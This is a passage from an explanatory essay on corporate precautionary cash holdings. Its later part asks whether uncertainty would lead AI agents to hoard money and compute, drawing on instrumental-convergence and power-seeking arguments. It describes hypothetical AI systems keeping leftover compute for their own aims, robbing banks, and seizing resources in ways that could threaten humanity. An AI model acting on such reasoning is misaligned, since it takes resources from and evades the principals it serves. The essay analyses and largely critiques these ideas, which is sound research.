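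Han and Qiu tested the prediction on quarterly data from listed American companies between 1997 and 2002. Financially constrained firms held more cash when their cash flow became more volatile, but unconstrained firms showed no systematic response.

This is better evidence for the theory than a correlation across all firms, and it makes it less likely that cash and volatility rise together merely because some industries have a lot of both. But it doesn't solve the survival problem. A firm that can always raise money will not close when its cash runs out, so failures would also produce a link between cash and volatility among constrained firms and none among the others.

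The test also requires economists to know which firms are constrained. They usually guess from a firm's size, its dividends or whether its bonds have a credit rating. Cho, McGowan and Schröder (2025), in *Defining current and expected financial constraints using AI*, instead used the annual filings in which managers of American listed companies must discuss their firms' finances and risks. They trained a language model, BERT, to find the passages about difficulty in raising money.

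In *Why do firms hoard cash?*, Cho, McGowan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to identify statements about constraints. People labelled a small set of passages, and the model learned from these and then selected more for people to check, especially ones it found hard to classify. After several rounds, they had nearly 24,000 labelled passages and the model was 94 percent accurate. Earlier methods searched for particular words, but BERT processes the whole sentence, so it can distinguish a firm that cannot borrow today from one that expects difficulty borrowing next year.

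Only the firms that expected constraints in the future saved part of their cash flow. Firms with no constraints did not, and neither did firms that were already constrained. *Reading between the lines*, a later paper by Cho, Görtz and colleagues covering filings up to 2024, reports that firms already in difficulty used their cash flow to reduce their debt.

The result helps explain the dispute over whether constrained firms save more of what they earn. Measures of constraint based on a firm's accounts mostly identify firms already in difficulty, but the theory is about firms that fear difficulty later. A study that groups the two together averages firms that are saving with firms that are paying off debts, so it may find a weak effect or none, depending on the mix.

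Firms therefore build reserves while they still can. About half of the firms in the filings were unconstrained, and most of the others were worried about the future rather than the present. Their fears seldom came true in the following year. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that firms act early enough to prevent the trouble. It could also mean that managers warn of more trouble than they expect, since investors may sue a company that fails to mention a risk.

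The filings also leave some doubt about cause, because a manager who has already decided to keep a lot of cash has a reason to write that money may be hard to raise. And the study measures only how firms respond to the prospect of costly finance, which is half of the theory. It does not show that they save more when their cash flow becomes more volatile.

### Uncertainty that firms did not choose

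To test whether uncertainty itself makes firms hold cash, economists need a source of uncertainty that doesn't come from the firms' own decisions. *The Finance Uncertainty Multiplier* (Alfaro, Bloom and Lin, 2017) uses swings in the prices of currencies and raw materials. When exchange rates swing more widely, a company that sells half its goods abroad becomes less certain of its income, while a chain of local restaurants is hardly affected. The exporter didn't cause the swings, so if its cash then rises by more than the restaurant chain's, the extra uncertainty is a likely cause.

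This method, called instrumental variables, showed that when firms faced more uncertainty, they held more cash and cut investment, hiring and dividends. The responses were strongest among financially constrained firms. In the version published in 2024, Alfaro and colleagues used firms' exposure to exchange rates, energy prices and government policy, and again found that constrained firms cut investment more than others did.

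This is the best evidence here that uncertainty causes firms to hold more cash. It depends on the assumption that volatile currency markets affect exporters' cash holdings only by making their future less certain. If banks also become less willing to lend to exporters at such times, some of the extra cash is a response to costlier finance. That would still be fairly consistent with the precautionary theory, since uncertainty and costlier finance are both reasons for precaution.

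The fall in investment makes the extra cash harder to interpret, because a firm that puts off building a factory until the outlook is clearer will have unspent money in the bank even if it never wanted a reserve. The cut in dividends suggests that firms were deliberately keeping money back, since a firm with more than it needed could have gone on paying its shareholders. But the two motives are hard to separate. One difference should be how long the cash lasts, since a firm spends the factory money when it builds the factory but holds a reserve for as long as it is at risk.

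Much recent work studies uncertainty about government policy, such as future taxes, regulation and trade rules. Nawaz, Iqbal and Kayani (2025), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Cash Holdings*, found that non-financial companies in Japan's Nikkei 225 share index held more cash when policy was more uncertain between 2003 and 2023. On its own, this is weak evidence that policy uncertainty caused companies to hold more cash. Every company in a country faces the same national policy at the same time, and the period included a global financial crisis and a pandemic, either of which could have raised both policy uncertainty and cash holdings.

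Tut (2019), in *Policy Uncertainty and Cash Dynamics*, examined how quickly firms return to their target level of cash. When policy became more uncertain, firms below their target rebuilt their cash faster, and firms above it ran their cash down more slowly. Suppose two firms have a target of 100, and one holds 80 and the other 120. In a normal year, each might close a quarter of the gap and end with 85 and 115. In an uncertain year, they might end with 90 and 118. Both then hold more than they would have in a normal year, though neither has changed its target. Some of the extra cash firms hold in uncertain times could therefore be temporary.

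### More cash, or safer cash?

All of these studies add together everything a firm counts as cash, from bank deposits to corporate bonds. In *Strategic Cash Portfolio Management in the Face of Policy Uncertainty*, Atanassov, Lattanzio and Ysmailov (2024) studied the mix of these assets and found that firms move out of riskier marketable securities and into safer, more liquid assets when policy becomes uncertain. The result held when they used instrumental variables and other measures of policy uncertainty.

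The version published in 2026 covers listed American industrial firms from 1990 to 2024. Nazarbayev University's *When Uncertainty Rises, Firms Rethink What “Cash” Means* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in policy uncertainty lowers marketable securities' share of firms' liquid holdings by 3.1 percent of its average. This is a small change. If the share were normally 20 percent, it would fall to about 19.4 percent.

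The shift into safer assets is larger among firms that are financially constrained, need a lot of outside money, face strong competition or own mainly intangible assets. A cash shortage would be most serious for these firms, so the pattern supports a precautionary explanation. Delayed investment partly offsets the shift, because a firm that has postponed a project may put the idle money into securities to earn a better return while it waits.

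Since the cash ratio counts securities and bank deposits alike, economists who looked only at that ratio would miss this response to uncertainty altogether.

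## What else makes firms hold so much cash?

Higher volatility accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the rise in American firms' average cash ratio between 1980 and 2006, so most of the increase had other causes. Over a longer period, corporate cash has also risen and fallen sharply at times when volatility barely changed.

### A century of corporate cash

For *The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (2017), Graham and Leary assembled the accounts of listed American industrial companies from 1920 to 2014, collecting much of the early data by hand.

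| Years | Average cash ratio | Average volatility of cash flow, relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1930 | 11.4% | 5% |
| 1931–1940 | 14.2% | 6% |
| 1941–1950 | 20.7% | 4% |
| 1951–1960 | 15.2% | 3% |
| 1961–1970 | 9.8% | 2% |
| 1971–1980 | 8.7% | 3% |
| 1981–1990 | 13.2% | 7% |
| 1991–2000 | 16.7% | 11% |
| 2001–2014 | 22.6% | 13% |

Since the 1970s, cash and volatility have risen together. But from the 1930s to the 1940s, average cash rose by 6.5 points while volatility fell. By the 1960s, cash had dropped by 11 points and volatility had fallen from 4 to 2 percent. Graham and Leary measured the link between the two over ten-year periods, and even the strongest link they found before 1980 implies that this fall in volatility would lower cash by only about 1 point.

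At any given time, firms in more volatile industries tended to hold more cash than other firms, although the estimates for 1944 to 1963 are too imprecise to rule out no difference. Volatility therefore predicts which firms hold a lot of cash better than it predicts when firms in general do. The best predictors of yearly changes in total corporate cash were that year's profits and investment.

Precaution may still have mattered in the 1930s and 1940s. Managers had recently seen how hard it could be to raise money, and government policy was unusually uncertain. In 1936 and 1937, the United States charged firms an extra tax on profits they did not pay out. Some firms kept more than 40 percent of their profits anyway, which suggests that they expected outside money to cost them more than the tax. Graham and Leary used this and other signs to identify financially constrained firms, and found that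 these firms added cash 35 to 73 percent faster than other firms between 1936 and 1945. Firms whose sales grew quickly did not add more cash than the rest, so a greater need for cash to make everyday payments is an unlikely cause. But unconstrained firms also added a lot, partly by buying government war bonds, so precaution cannot explain the whole increase.

The rise after 1980 came mainly from new companies. Between 1980 and 2000, the average cash ratio rose by about 0.4 points a year, even though individual firms' ratios fell by about the same amount on average. Companies newly listed on Nasdaq, many of them in technology and health care, started out with far more cash than earlier newcomers. Large firms' cash holdings changed little until about 2000, when they began to rise too. The two increases may well have different causes.

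### Assets that lenders won't accept

The newcomers owned fewer things a lender could seize. If a borrower fails to repay, a bank can sell the borrower's factory, but it would get little for a half-developed drug or a well-trained sales team. Economists call such assets intangible.

The firm in the earlier example needs 100 next year and will have a cash flow of either 60 or 140. If a bank will lend it 40 against a building at no extra cost, it needs no reserve. If it sells the building and spends the money on research, it can no longer get that loan, so it has a reason to hold 40 in cash even though its cash flow is no more volatile than before.

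In *Rising Intangible Capital, Shrinking Debt Capacity, and the US Corporate Savings Glut* (2013), Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Sim tested this idea on American companies from 1970 to 2010. They estimated intangible assets, most of which company accounts leave out, by adding up past spending on research, software and part of general administration, and writing off some of the total each year. By this measure, the average firm's intangible assets grew from about 5 percent of its other assets to about 60 percent. The quarter of firms with the fewest intangible assets held about 8 percent of their assets in cash, and the quarter with the most held about 23 percent. Falato and colleagues calculated that intangible assets explain almost as much of the rise in cash since the 1980s as all other factors together.

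Intangible assets make firms hold cash as a precaution, because these assets make it harder to borrow in an emergency. The finding therefore supports the theory that firms save because outside finance is costly. It mainly weakens the claim that growing volatility caused the increase in cash holdings.

If firms save because they can't borrow against research, they should draw on their cash when research spending rises. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) reports that the average cash ratio, weighted by firm size, rose by 9.1 points between 1990 and 2010, then fell by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024 as research spending grew. Among the most cash-rich firms, at the 90th percentile, it fell by 14.9 points. The St. Louis Fed connects these changes with investment in AI and suggests that firms had saved some of the earlier cash to pay for future innovation. This explanation is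 plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because many other things changed in those years. For example, the pandemic may have made cash holdings unusually high in 2020.

### Cash for losses a firm expects

Some cash that looks like a reserve is money a firm already plans to spend. Suppose a drug company knows it will spend 5 more than it earns every month for a year and then become profitable. If it raises 60 by selling new shares in January, it begins the year with 60 in cash and ends with none, so it holds 30 on average. None of this cash is precautionary, because the company knows what it will need. It raises the money all at once to avoid paying the fixed cost of a share sale every month.

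Denis and McKeon (2018) found in *Persistent Operating Losses and Corporate Financial Policies* that many American companies now resemble this one. In 1979, 9 percent of listed firms had negative cash flow from operations. In several recent years the share exceeded 30 percent, and a typical run of losses lasted four years. Between 1970 and 2015, average cash rose from 6.6 to 45 percent of assets at loss-making firms and from 8.6 to 16.3 percent at other firms. Loss-making firms accounted for more than half of the increase in average cash.

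These firms seem to anticipate their losses, since those at the start of a long run of losses held more cash than those about to have a single bad year. After selling shares, the typical loss-making firm had enough cash to last between 6 and 18 months. Cash balances grew over the last two decades of the data because the firms were spending faster, and this period did not lengthen. *Persistent negative cash flows, staged financing, and the stockpiling of cash balances* (Denis and McKeon, 2021) describes a repeating cycle in which such firms sell shares, run down the money and sell shares again.

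Expected losses also seem to explain saving by research-intensive firms better than expensive outside money does. If research made firms save mainly by making outside money expensive, cash should have grown strongly at all research-intensive firms. It grew by 43 percent on average at those whose cash flow was usually positive, and by 744 percent at those with the largest losses.

Denis and McKeon acknowledge that some of this money is still precautionary, because a firm rarely knows how long its losses will last. But their results are a reason to doubt the usual estimates of how volatility affects cash, which typically control for a firm's cash flow by assuming its effect is linear. In recent decades the relationship has been U-shaped, with high cash at both very profitable firms and heavy loss-makers. If heavy loss-makers also have volatile cash flows, a regression can attribute to volatility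 some of the money they have set aside for next year's bills.

### Saving for an opportunity

Firms may also save because their prospects have improved. In *Tariffs, Corporate Cash Holdings, and Innovation*, Adler, Ahn and Dao (2025) found that large firms in major G7 economies held more cash when their country's trading partners cut import tariffs, which made it easier to sell abroad. Cuts in their own country's tariffs had no such effect. The firms added cash before the foreign cuts took effect, and afterwards they spent more on research and applied for more patents.

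The chance to innovate probably came before the extra export sales that could have paid for it, so firms needed money in advance. Adler and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which firms hold a larger cash buffer when they expect a higher return on innovation. Such a firm can want more cash without facing more uncertainty, if it expects to have more worth spending it on.

### Profits kept abroad

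The explanations so far fit young, research-intensive companies better than the giants whose cash began to rise around 2000. Tax was probably more important for large multinationals. Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed the foreign profits of its companies at up to 35 percent, minus any tax already paid abroad, but only when they brought the money home. In an example from Graham and Leary, a company earns $100 in Ireland and pays 12 percent tax there, which leaves $88. If it brings the money to the United States, it pays another $23 in tax and keeps $65. Companies could postpone the US tax for as long as they left the money abroad, and they often held it as cash.

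In 2007, Fritz Foley, Jay Hartzell, Sheridan Titman and Garry Twite showed that American firms held more cash when they would owe more tax on bringing foreign profits home, and that they held it in the subsidiaries whose profits would be taxed most on return. In *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (2019), Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen used a compulsory government survey to find where multinationals kept their cash. Between 1998 and 2008, foreign cash grew to 5.4 times its original level, while domestic cash grew to 1.9 times. By 2008, subsidiaries in Bermuda, which had no corporate tax, held 9.9 percent of the foreign cash but made 1.1 percent of the foreign sales.

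The usual precautionary factors explained domestic cash fairly well but had little to do with foreign cash. Lower foreign tax rates account for 79 percent of the rise in foreign cash relative to assets, according to Faulkender and colleagues.

Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2012), in *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, doubt that taxes explain the increase. They found that American multinationals held about as much cash as similar domestic firms in the late 1990s, but after the 2008 financial crisis they held more, by over 3 percent of assets. A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring profits home cheaply for a short time, but it did not reduce multinationals' cash. Firms did not hold more cash after becoming multinational, and multinationals that did no research had no unusual increase in cash.

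The finding about research is weaker evidence against the tax explanation than it seems. A company can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in Bermuda more easily than it can move a steel mill. Its other subsidiaries then pay to use the patent, which moves profits to a place with no tax. Faulkender and colleagues found that 92 percent of the growth in foreign cash was at firms that had both intangible assets and substantial sales between their own subsidiaries.

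The failed tax holiday is a stronger objection. Pinkowitz and colleagues suggest that the tax may have affected where firms kept their cash more than how much they held. But if multinationals had only moved cash abroad, their domestic cash should have grown more slowly than that of purely domestic firms, and it grew slightly faster, by 90 percent compared with 80 percent. Taxes therefore probably raised the total, and the extra cash was a poor reserve against trouble at home because using it there meant paying the tax.

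The 2017 tax reform removed the incentive to keep profits abroad. In a later version of their study, *The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (2018), Graham and Leary expected multinationals' cash to fall toward pre-2000 levels. Corporate cash overall has not fallen that far. According to Bolton and colleagues, the median American firm had a cash ratio of 16.4 percent in 2022, compared with 5.4 percent in 1970. Chen and colleagues put the average ratio at 22.7 percent in 2024.

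These figures weight small and large firms equally, so they are a weak test of a prediction about multinationals. The St. Louis Fed's measure is a better test because it gives more weight to large firms, and it fell 3.4 points after 2020. The tax explanation predicts a fall, but this one reversed only about a third of the rise between 1990 and 2010, and higher research spending could also have caused it.

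### Managers who would rather keep the money

All these explanations assume that managers hold cash to benefit shareholders. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers might keep it for their own benefit. He focused on free cash flow, the money left after a firm has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders would be better off if the firm returned this money to them, but managers may prefer to spend it on perks or on expanding the company, since running a larger company often brings more pay and prestige.

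Investors who expect this will value the company's cash below its face value. Suppose a firm has $100 million to spare, and investors think there is an even chance that its managers will use it to buy a rival worth only $70 million. The cash is then worth $85 million to shareholders, or 85 cents on the dollar. In 2007 Amy Dittmar and Jan Mahrt-Smith estimated such values from how companies' share prices moved with their cash holdings. They found that a dollar was worth between 42 and 88 cents at badly governed firms, where shareholders have little control over managers, and roughly twice as much at well-governed ones.

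An extra dollar of cash is worth more than a dollar at a financially constrained firm and less than a dollar at a firm whose managers waste money, so its value helps distinguish useful reserves from wasteful ones. The test is imperfect because a dollar held in Ireland is also worth less than a dollar if it will be taxed when the firm brings it home.

The amount of cash a firm holds is a much less reliable sign. According to research that Graham and Leary review, firms hold more cash in countries that protect investors poorly. American private companies, whose owners can usually watch managers more closely, hold about half as much as public ones. Yet public companies with strong defences against takeovers hold less cash than others, because their managers quickly spend it on bad acquisitions. Better oversight could even increase a firm's cash, if it leads shareholders to trust managers with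 a larger reserve.

Self-interested managers are also an unlikely cause of most of the recent increase. Pinkowitz and colleagues found that badly governed firms added less cash than others during the 2000s, in line with earlier tests by Bates, Kahle and Stulz. This explanation also doesn't fit the loss-making firms that account for so much of the rise very well. Denis and McKeon note that these firms' managers own unusually large stakes and often have to ask investors for more money. However, one study that Graham and Leary cite blames the increase on managers who own too few shares. The evidence that bad governance makes cash less valuable is stronger than the evidence that it makes firms hold more.

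Jensen's argument suggests a different reason why an AI might keep resources. In economists' terms, a manager is an agent acting on behalf of principals, the shareholders, and an AI system working for a company is in a similar position. Suppose the company gives it 1,000 hours of compute for a project and it finishes with 300 hours left. A system acting out of precaution might keep them in case it needed them later and could not get more. A system that behaved like Jensen's manager would keep them for its own uses, even if the company had better uses for them and even if there was no uncertainty about the future.

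This can happen only if the AI's aims differ from the company's and the company cannot easily see or reclaim what is left. A guaranteed supply of compute would remove much of the reason for a precautionary reserve, but it would not solve this problem. Jensen's remedy for firms was debt, because interest payments force managers to hand over cash. A company could similarly make an AI's compute allowance expire at the end of each project. It would also need to check how the AI had used the allowance, because an agent that wastes resources quickly may have little left over, like the managers who make bad acquisitions.

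## Does uncertainty give an agent with unknown goals a reason to want money and compute?

Economists know roughly what households and firms want money for. A future AI agent might have almost any goal, so an argument that it would gather money and compute can't depend on what it would use them for.

### The original argument leaves the agent's uncertainty out

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro's talk on the paper, named space, time, matter and free energy as resources that help with almost every goal. Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that only wants to play chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy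 chess books and tutors, so even this goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it gets them early, and can keep them from rivals.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He expected very different agents to seek some of the same means, including survival, better technology and resources.

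Neither argument requires the agent to be uncertain about anything. It is the observer who doesn't know the agent's goal and so looks for things that would help with most goals. A chess robot that could foresee all its purchases would still want enough money to pay for them. If the robot can't foresee what it will need, it may also want more money than it plans to spend, or prefer money to chess books.

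Bostrom gives one case in which doubt could keep an agent accumulating resources. Suppose its only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check again and again. But each check is worth less than the one before, so the agent goes on forever only if checking has no downside. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it has failed, and each check halves the remaining chance. If each check has a downside equal to 0.01 percent of the goal's value, the agent should stop after six.

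### Robust plans and control of resources

Arguments about AI often describe resources as a form of power. Levinstein and Rushing point out that "power" has several meanings, and that an agent can have one kind without the others.

| Kind of power | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Being able to direct or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work | The president of the United States |
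| Goal robustness | Being well placed to reach one particular goal, whatever happens | A chess player who controls the centre of the board |
| Goal-agnostic power | Being well placed to reach most of the goals that an observer thinks the agent might have | An agent that stays alive |

Taxi money provides goal robustness for the traveller whose bus breaks down, and it matters only because it lets the traveller change plans. Trying options in a sensible order can provide some of the same robustness. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, a traveller who tries the train first can still take a taxi, but starting with the taxi means giving up the train.

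Levinstein and Rushing think it is predictable that an agent will want robust plans, although it might still gamble on a fragile plan that offers a small chance of extreme success. They find it much harder to predict whether the agent will want control of resources, because that depends on its goal and abilities. A car makes someone's commute more reliable only if they can drive. Money is of little use to someone who wants to be a monk. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to earn it.

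Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might do better by ensuring there is an economy that can keep making and improving chips than by seizing the world's chip factories. It might also want people around to trade with, especially if it had no body. But taking control could be its best plan if humans threatened its survival or needed the same scarce material. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat to humanity.

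The π example is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI that relies on an economy for its chips has a reason to influence that economy's laws, trade and energy supply, and enough of that influence amounts to control of resources. Still, Levinstein and Rushing are right that the step from robust plans to control of resources needs its own argument. A simple model shows how far uncertainty alone can move an agent toward controlling resources.

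### A tool now or money later

Suppose an agent will need exactly one tool and doesn't yet know which. The right tool is worth V to it and a wrong one is worth nothing. It can buy its best guess today at a price of 1, with probability p of being right. Or it can keep its money until it knows which tool it needs, and then buy that tool at the higher price of 1 + m. On average,

buying now gives pV − 1

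waiting gives V − (1 + m)

so keeping the money is better when

(1 − p)V > m

If V is 10 and m is 2, the agent should wait whenever p is below 0.8. With a 70 percent chance of guessing right, it gains 6 on average by buying now and 7 by waiting. With a 90 percent chance, it gains 8 on average by buying now, which is more than it gains by waiting.

The agent cares only about average outcomes, so its reason for holding money comes from its circumstances rather than its preferences. It holds money because it can't return a tool if it buys the wrong one. If the seller exchanged tools for free, the agent would buy one immediately, however unsure it was.

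Uncertainty here mainly changes the form of the agent's wealth. An agent that starts with 3 has the same wealth whether it keeps all 3 in money or spends 1 on a tool. But uncertainty can also make additional money more useful, since waiting requires 3 and an agent that already knew the right tool would need only 1. The next table shows how much more useful it becomes for an agent whose guess has even odds of being right, counting leftover money at face value.

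| Money at the start | Best plan | Expected value at the end | Value at the end if the agent knew the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | Guess | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | Wait | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | Guess, and buy the right tool later if wrong | 11.5 | 13 |
| 5 | Guess, and buy the right tool later if wrong | 12.5 | 14 |

Not knowing the right tool lowers the agent's payoff by 5 if it starts with 1 or 2 units of money, but only by 1.5 if it starts with 4, because it can then afford a wrong guess. Money beyond 4 doesn't reduce this loss any further, so a fifth unit is worth exactly as much to this agent as to one with perfect foresight. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to want more money only up to a limit, which depends on the price of the tools. A firm's cash reserve has a similar limit.

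### Waiting pays only if the agent will learn something

The model assumes that the agent eventually finds out which tool it needs. Suppose that waiting only improves its chance of choosing correctly from p to q. Keeping the money is then better when

(q − p)V > m

If V is 10, m is 2 and the odds today are even, the agent should wait only if it expects to be more than 70 percent sure later. An agent that expects to be just as unsure next year should guess now and pay the lower price.

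Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, made this point about decisions in general. They relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and use this to explain why people hold liquid assets and delay investments they can't reverse. Titman (1985), in *Urban Land Prices Under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to building plots. An owner who builds offices today can't easily turn them into flats, so the right to choose later makes vacant land relatively more valuable when it is very unclear which building will be best.

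The chaos argument therefore supports holding money only for surprises that an agent can't foresee far in advance but can recognise in time to buy what it needs, such as a broken-down bus. Money doesn't help against a disaster that is over before the agent knows it has started.

### Why an observer often can't rank options by power

The agent in the model had a known goal. Tarsney asks what an observer could predict about an agent that maximises expected utility but whose goal is completely unknown. He treats its goal as random, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants most. He measures its power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and how likely it could make them.

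Suppose an agent must choose between two positions. The first lets it have either a trophy or a garden, and the second lets it have a trophy, a garden or a library. There is a one-in-three chance that it wants the library most, in which case it chooses the second position. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either position, and Tarsney assumes that it picks at random. It therefore chooses the second position two-thirds of the time. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose a position that offers more options, but isn't certain to.

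The prediction becomes certain if the better position improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Suppose an agent chooses one of three outcomes and gets it 60 percent of the time, with the other two equally likely if it fails. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the three would prefer to succeed 80 percent of the time, and would accept at least a small risk to get there. Money and compute would improve an agent's chances in this way only under the idealisation that Tarsney warns about. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

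Such trade-offs can make it impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves this by comparing two abilities. If there are four possible outcomes, for example, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
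|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An observer who doesn't know whether an agent is easy or hard to please can't predict which ability it would choose, or whether it would keep a reserve. An easy-to-please agent mostly wants protection against the few outcomes it dislikes, which a reserve might provide, but a hard-to-please agent might do better to stake the whole reserve on a long shot.

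### What random goals do and don't favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies an agent with random desires, an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping later choices open and, in many decisions, towards preserving its own desires, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

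The preference for predictable actions comes from averaging. An action with one certain result might be just what Sia wants or just what it doesn't. An action with a hundred possible results will probably be middling, because the good and bad ones partly cancel out. The best option is therefore more likely to be a predictable one. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three actions, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources makes the future more predictable, and suspects that new technology often makes it less predictable.

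Gallow explains the preference for later choices with a game. Each day Sia is offered a different prize and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five equally promising prizes, the first has a one-in-five chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia waits four times out of five.

Keeping choices open can mean taking risks. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Only roulette can lead to further choices, so random desires make Sia more likely to play.

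This preference suggests that an agent with unknown goals would rather have money than a particular tool. A voucher for any one of five tools is at least as good as a particular one of them, whatever the agent's goal. But this is again a preference about the form of the agent's holdings, and it gives the agent no reason to work for a second voucher.

None of these games includes a resource that Sia could gather in one decision and spend in many later ones, as a company does with money. Gallow shows that random desires alone don't produce a general bias towards resources, but leaves open whether Sia would want them in a more realistic setting. Tarsney likewise reads Gallow's work as showing a lack of support for the convergence thesis, not as a full case against it.

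### From keeping options open to hoarding

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that underlies most later attempts to prove that AI agents would seek power. They consider an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each, and ask what it would do under most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room with two other states and stay in whichever it likes better. If the rewards for the three states are 1, 2 and 3, in random order, the best state is in the room two-thirds of the time. In those cases, an agent that cares mainly about the long run will avoid shutting down. The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments and shows that keeping more options open is better under most assignments of rewards.

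Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this doesn't show that AI agents would hoard resources. The theorem is about options, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad accepts that agents may want to be better placed to reach their goals. But an agent that wants to save whales also has that motive, and the theorem doesn't show that it would have to take resources from people.

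Thorstad also questions what counts as an option. Suppose designers add a "Dreamland" of many connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make a dangerous agent harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all that sheep-counting as much the same and not be tempted, but then the number of states doesn't show how many meaningful options an agent has, and the argument about avoiding shutdown relied on counting states.

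The objection also applies to money. A balance that could buy a thousand products gives an agent a thousand options, but if the agent wants only three of those products, the other options don't matter to it.

Thorstad also criticizes the use of random goals. If a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, swapping the numbers that represent those preferences would reverse them, but this doesn't mean the person came close to being a robber. Training doesn't assign an AI's goals by shuffling numbers either, so what most possible agents would do may be a poor guide to what a trained one will do.

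This is a good objection to predictions from random goals, but it doesn't show that trained AI agents will have safe goals. Thorstad relies partly on the answers of GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, which refused to consider giving people tumours to find a cancer cure faster. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a capable agent would act under pressure, so tests of AI behaviour matter more here.

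Thorstad and Gallow both stress the difference between benefiting from something and pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if sure of going unpunished. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly accept that extra resources could help an AI achieve other goals, depending on the system and its constraints, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

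### When extra options are not free

One modest result still holds despite these objections. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to be worse off if it receives an extra option for free and nothing else changes, because it can ignore the option. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for such an agent.

Money and compute are rarely free in this sense. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to make it, because it isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Even free options take time to compare, so people sometimes prefer a short menu.

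Gathering resources also takes time away from the goal. Gallow notes that if Sia's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling anything first would only make them wait longer. In the tool model, a fourth unit of money raises the agent's expected result from 10 to 11.5. But if earning that unit delays the work until the right tool is worth only 8, the expected result falls to 9.5, and the agent would have done better with 3 units.

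Other people may also resist. Suppose that when the agent tries to gather more money, there is some chance that they take everything it has, leaving it with 0.

| Money before and after | Expected value without the attempt | Expected value if nobody resists | Highest chance of losing everything that the agent should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| From 3 to 4 | 10 | 11.5 | 13% |
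| From 5 to 6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 7% |

The agent with the least money should take the largest risk, because more money could greatly improve its chance of getting the right tool. An agent that already has an adequate reserve has more to lose and less to gain. In this model, giving an AI a reasonable budget would make it less willing to provoke people, as long as its goal is limited. An agent that could always turn more compute into more of what it wants would not become cautious in the same way.

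Sometimes an agent is better off without an option because others can predict how the agent would use it. Gallow describes a reliable predictor that has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would later hand one back. If Sia learned what the predictor had foreseen, it would have no reason to hand anything back. The predictor would have foreseen that too, and given it nothing. Sia therefore does best to give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hand back one more and keep the remaining 9. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the predictor's gift depends on what Sia will know.

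These limits on accumulation matter less to an agent that expects to overcome any resistance. Tarsney points out that the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would appeal to almost every agent, whatever its goal, and that some would run large risks to get it. The exceptions are agents that can already expect a very good result without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may reveal relatively little about what future AIs will do if they have to live among many rivals, as even the most powerful people do today.

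## Do today's AI systems save as a precaution?

The best evidence on how AI systems respond to uncertainty comes from gambles, not from saving. A gamble can show that a system is risk-averse, but a risk-averse agent saves as a precaution only if it is also prudent or if its circumstances make a shortage harmful. The rest of the evidence comes from the advice AI systems give about saving and the choices they make when they could run out of money.

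### How current models choose between gambles

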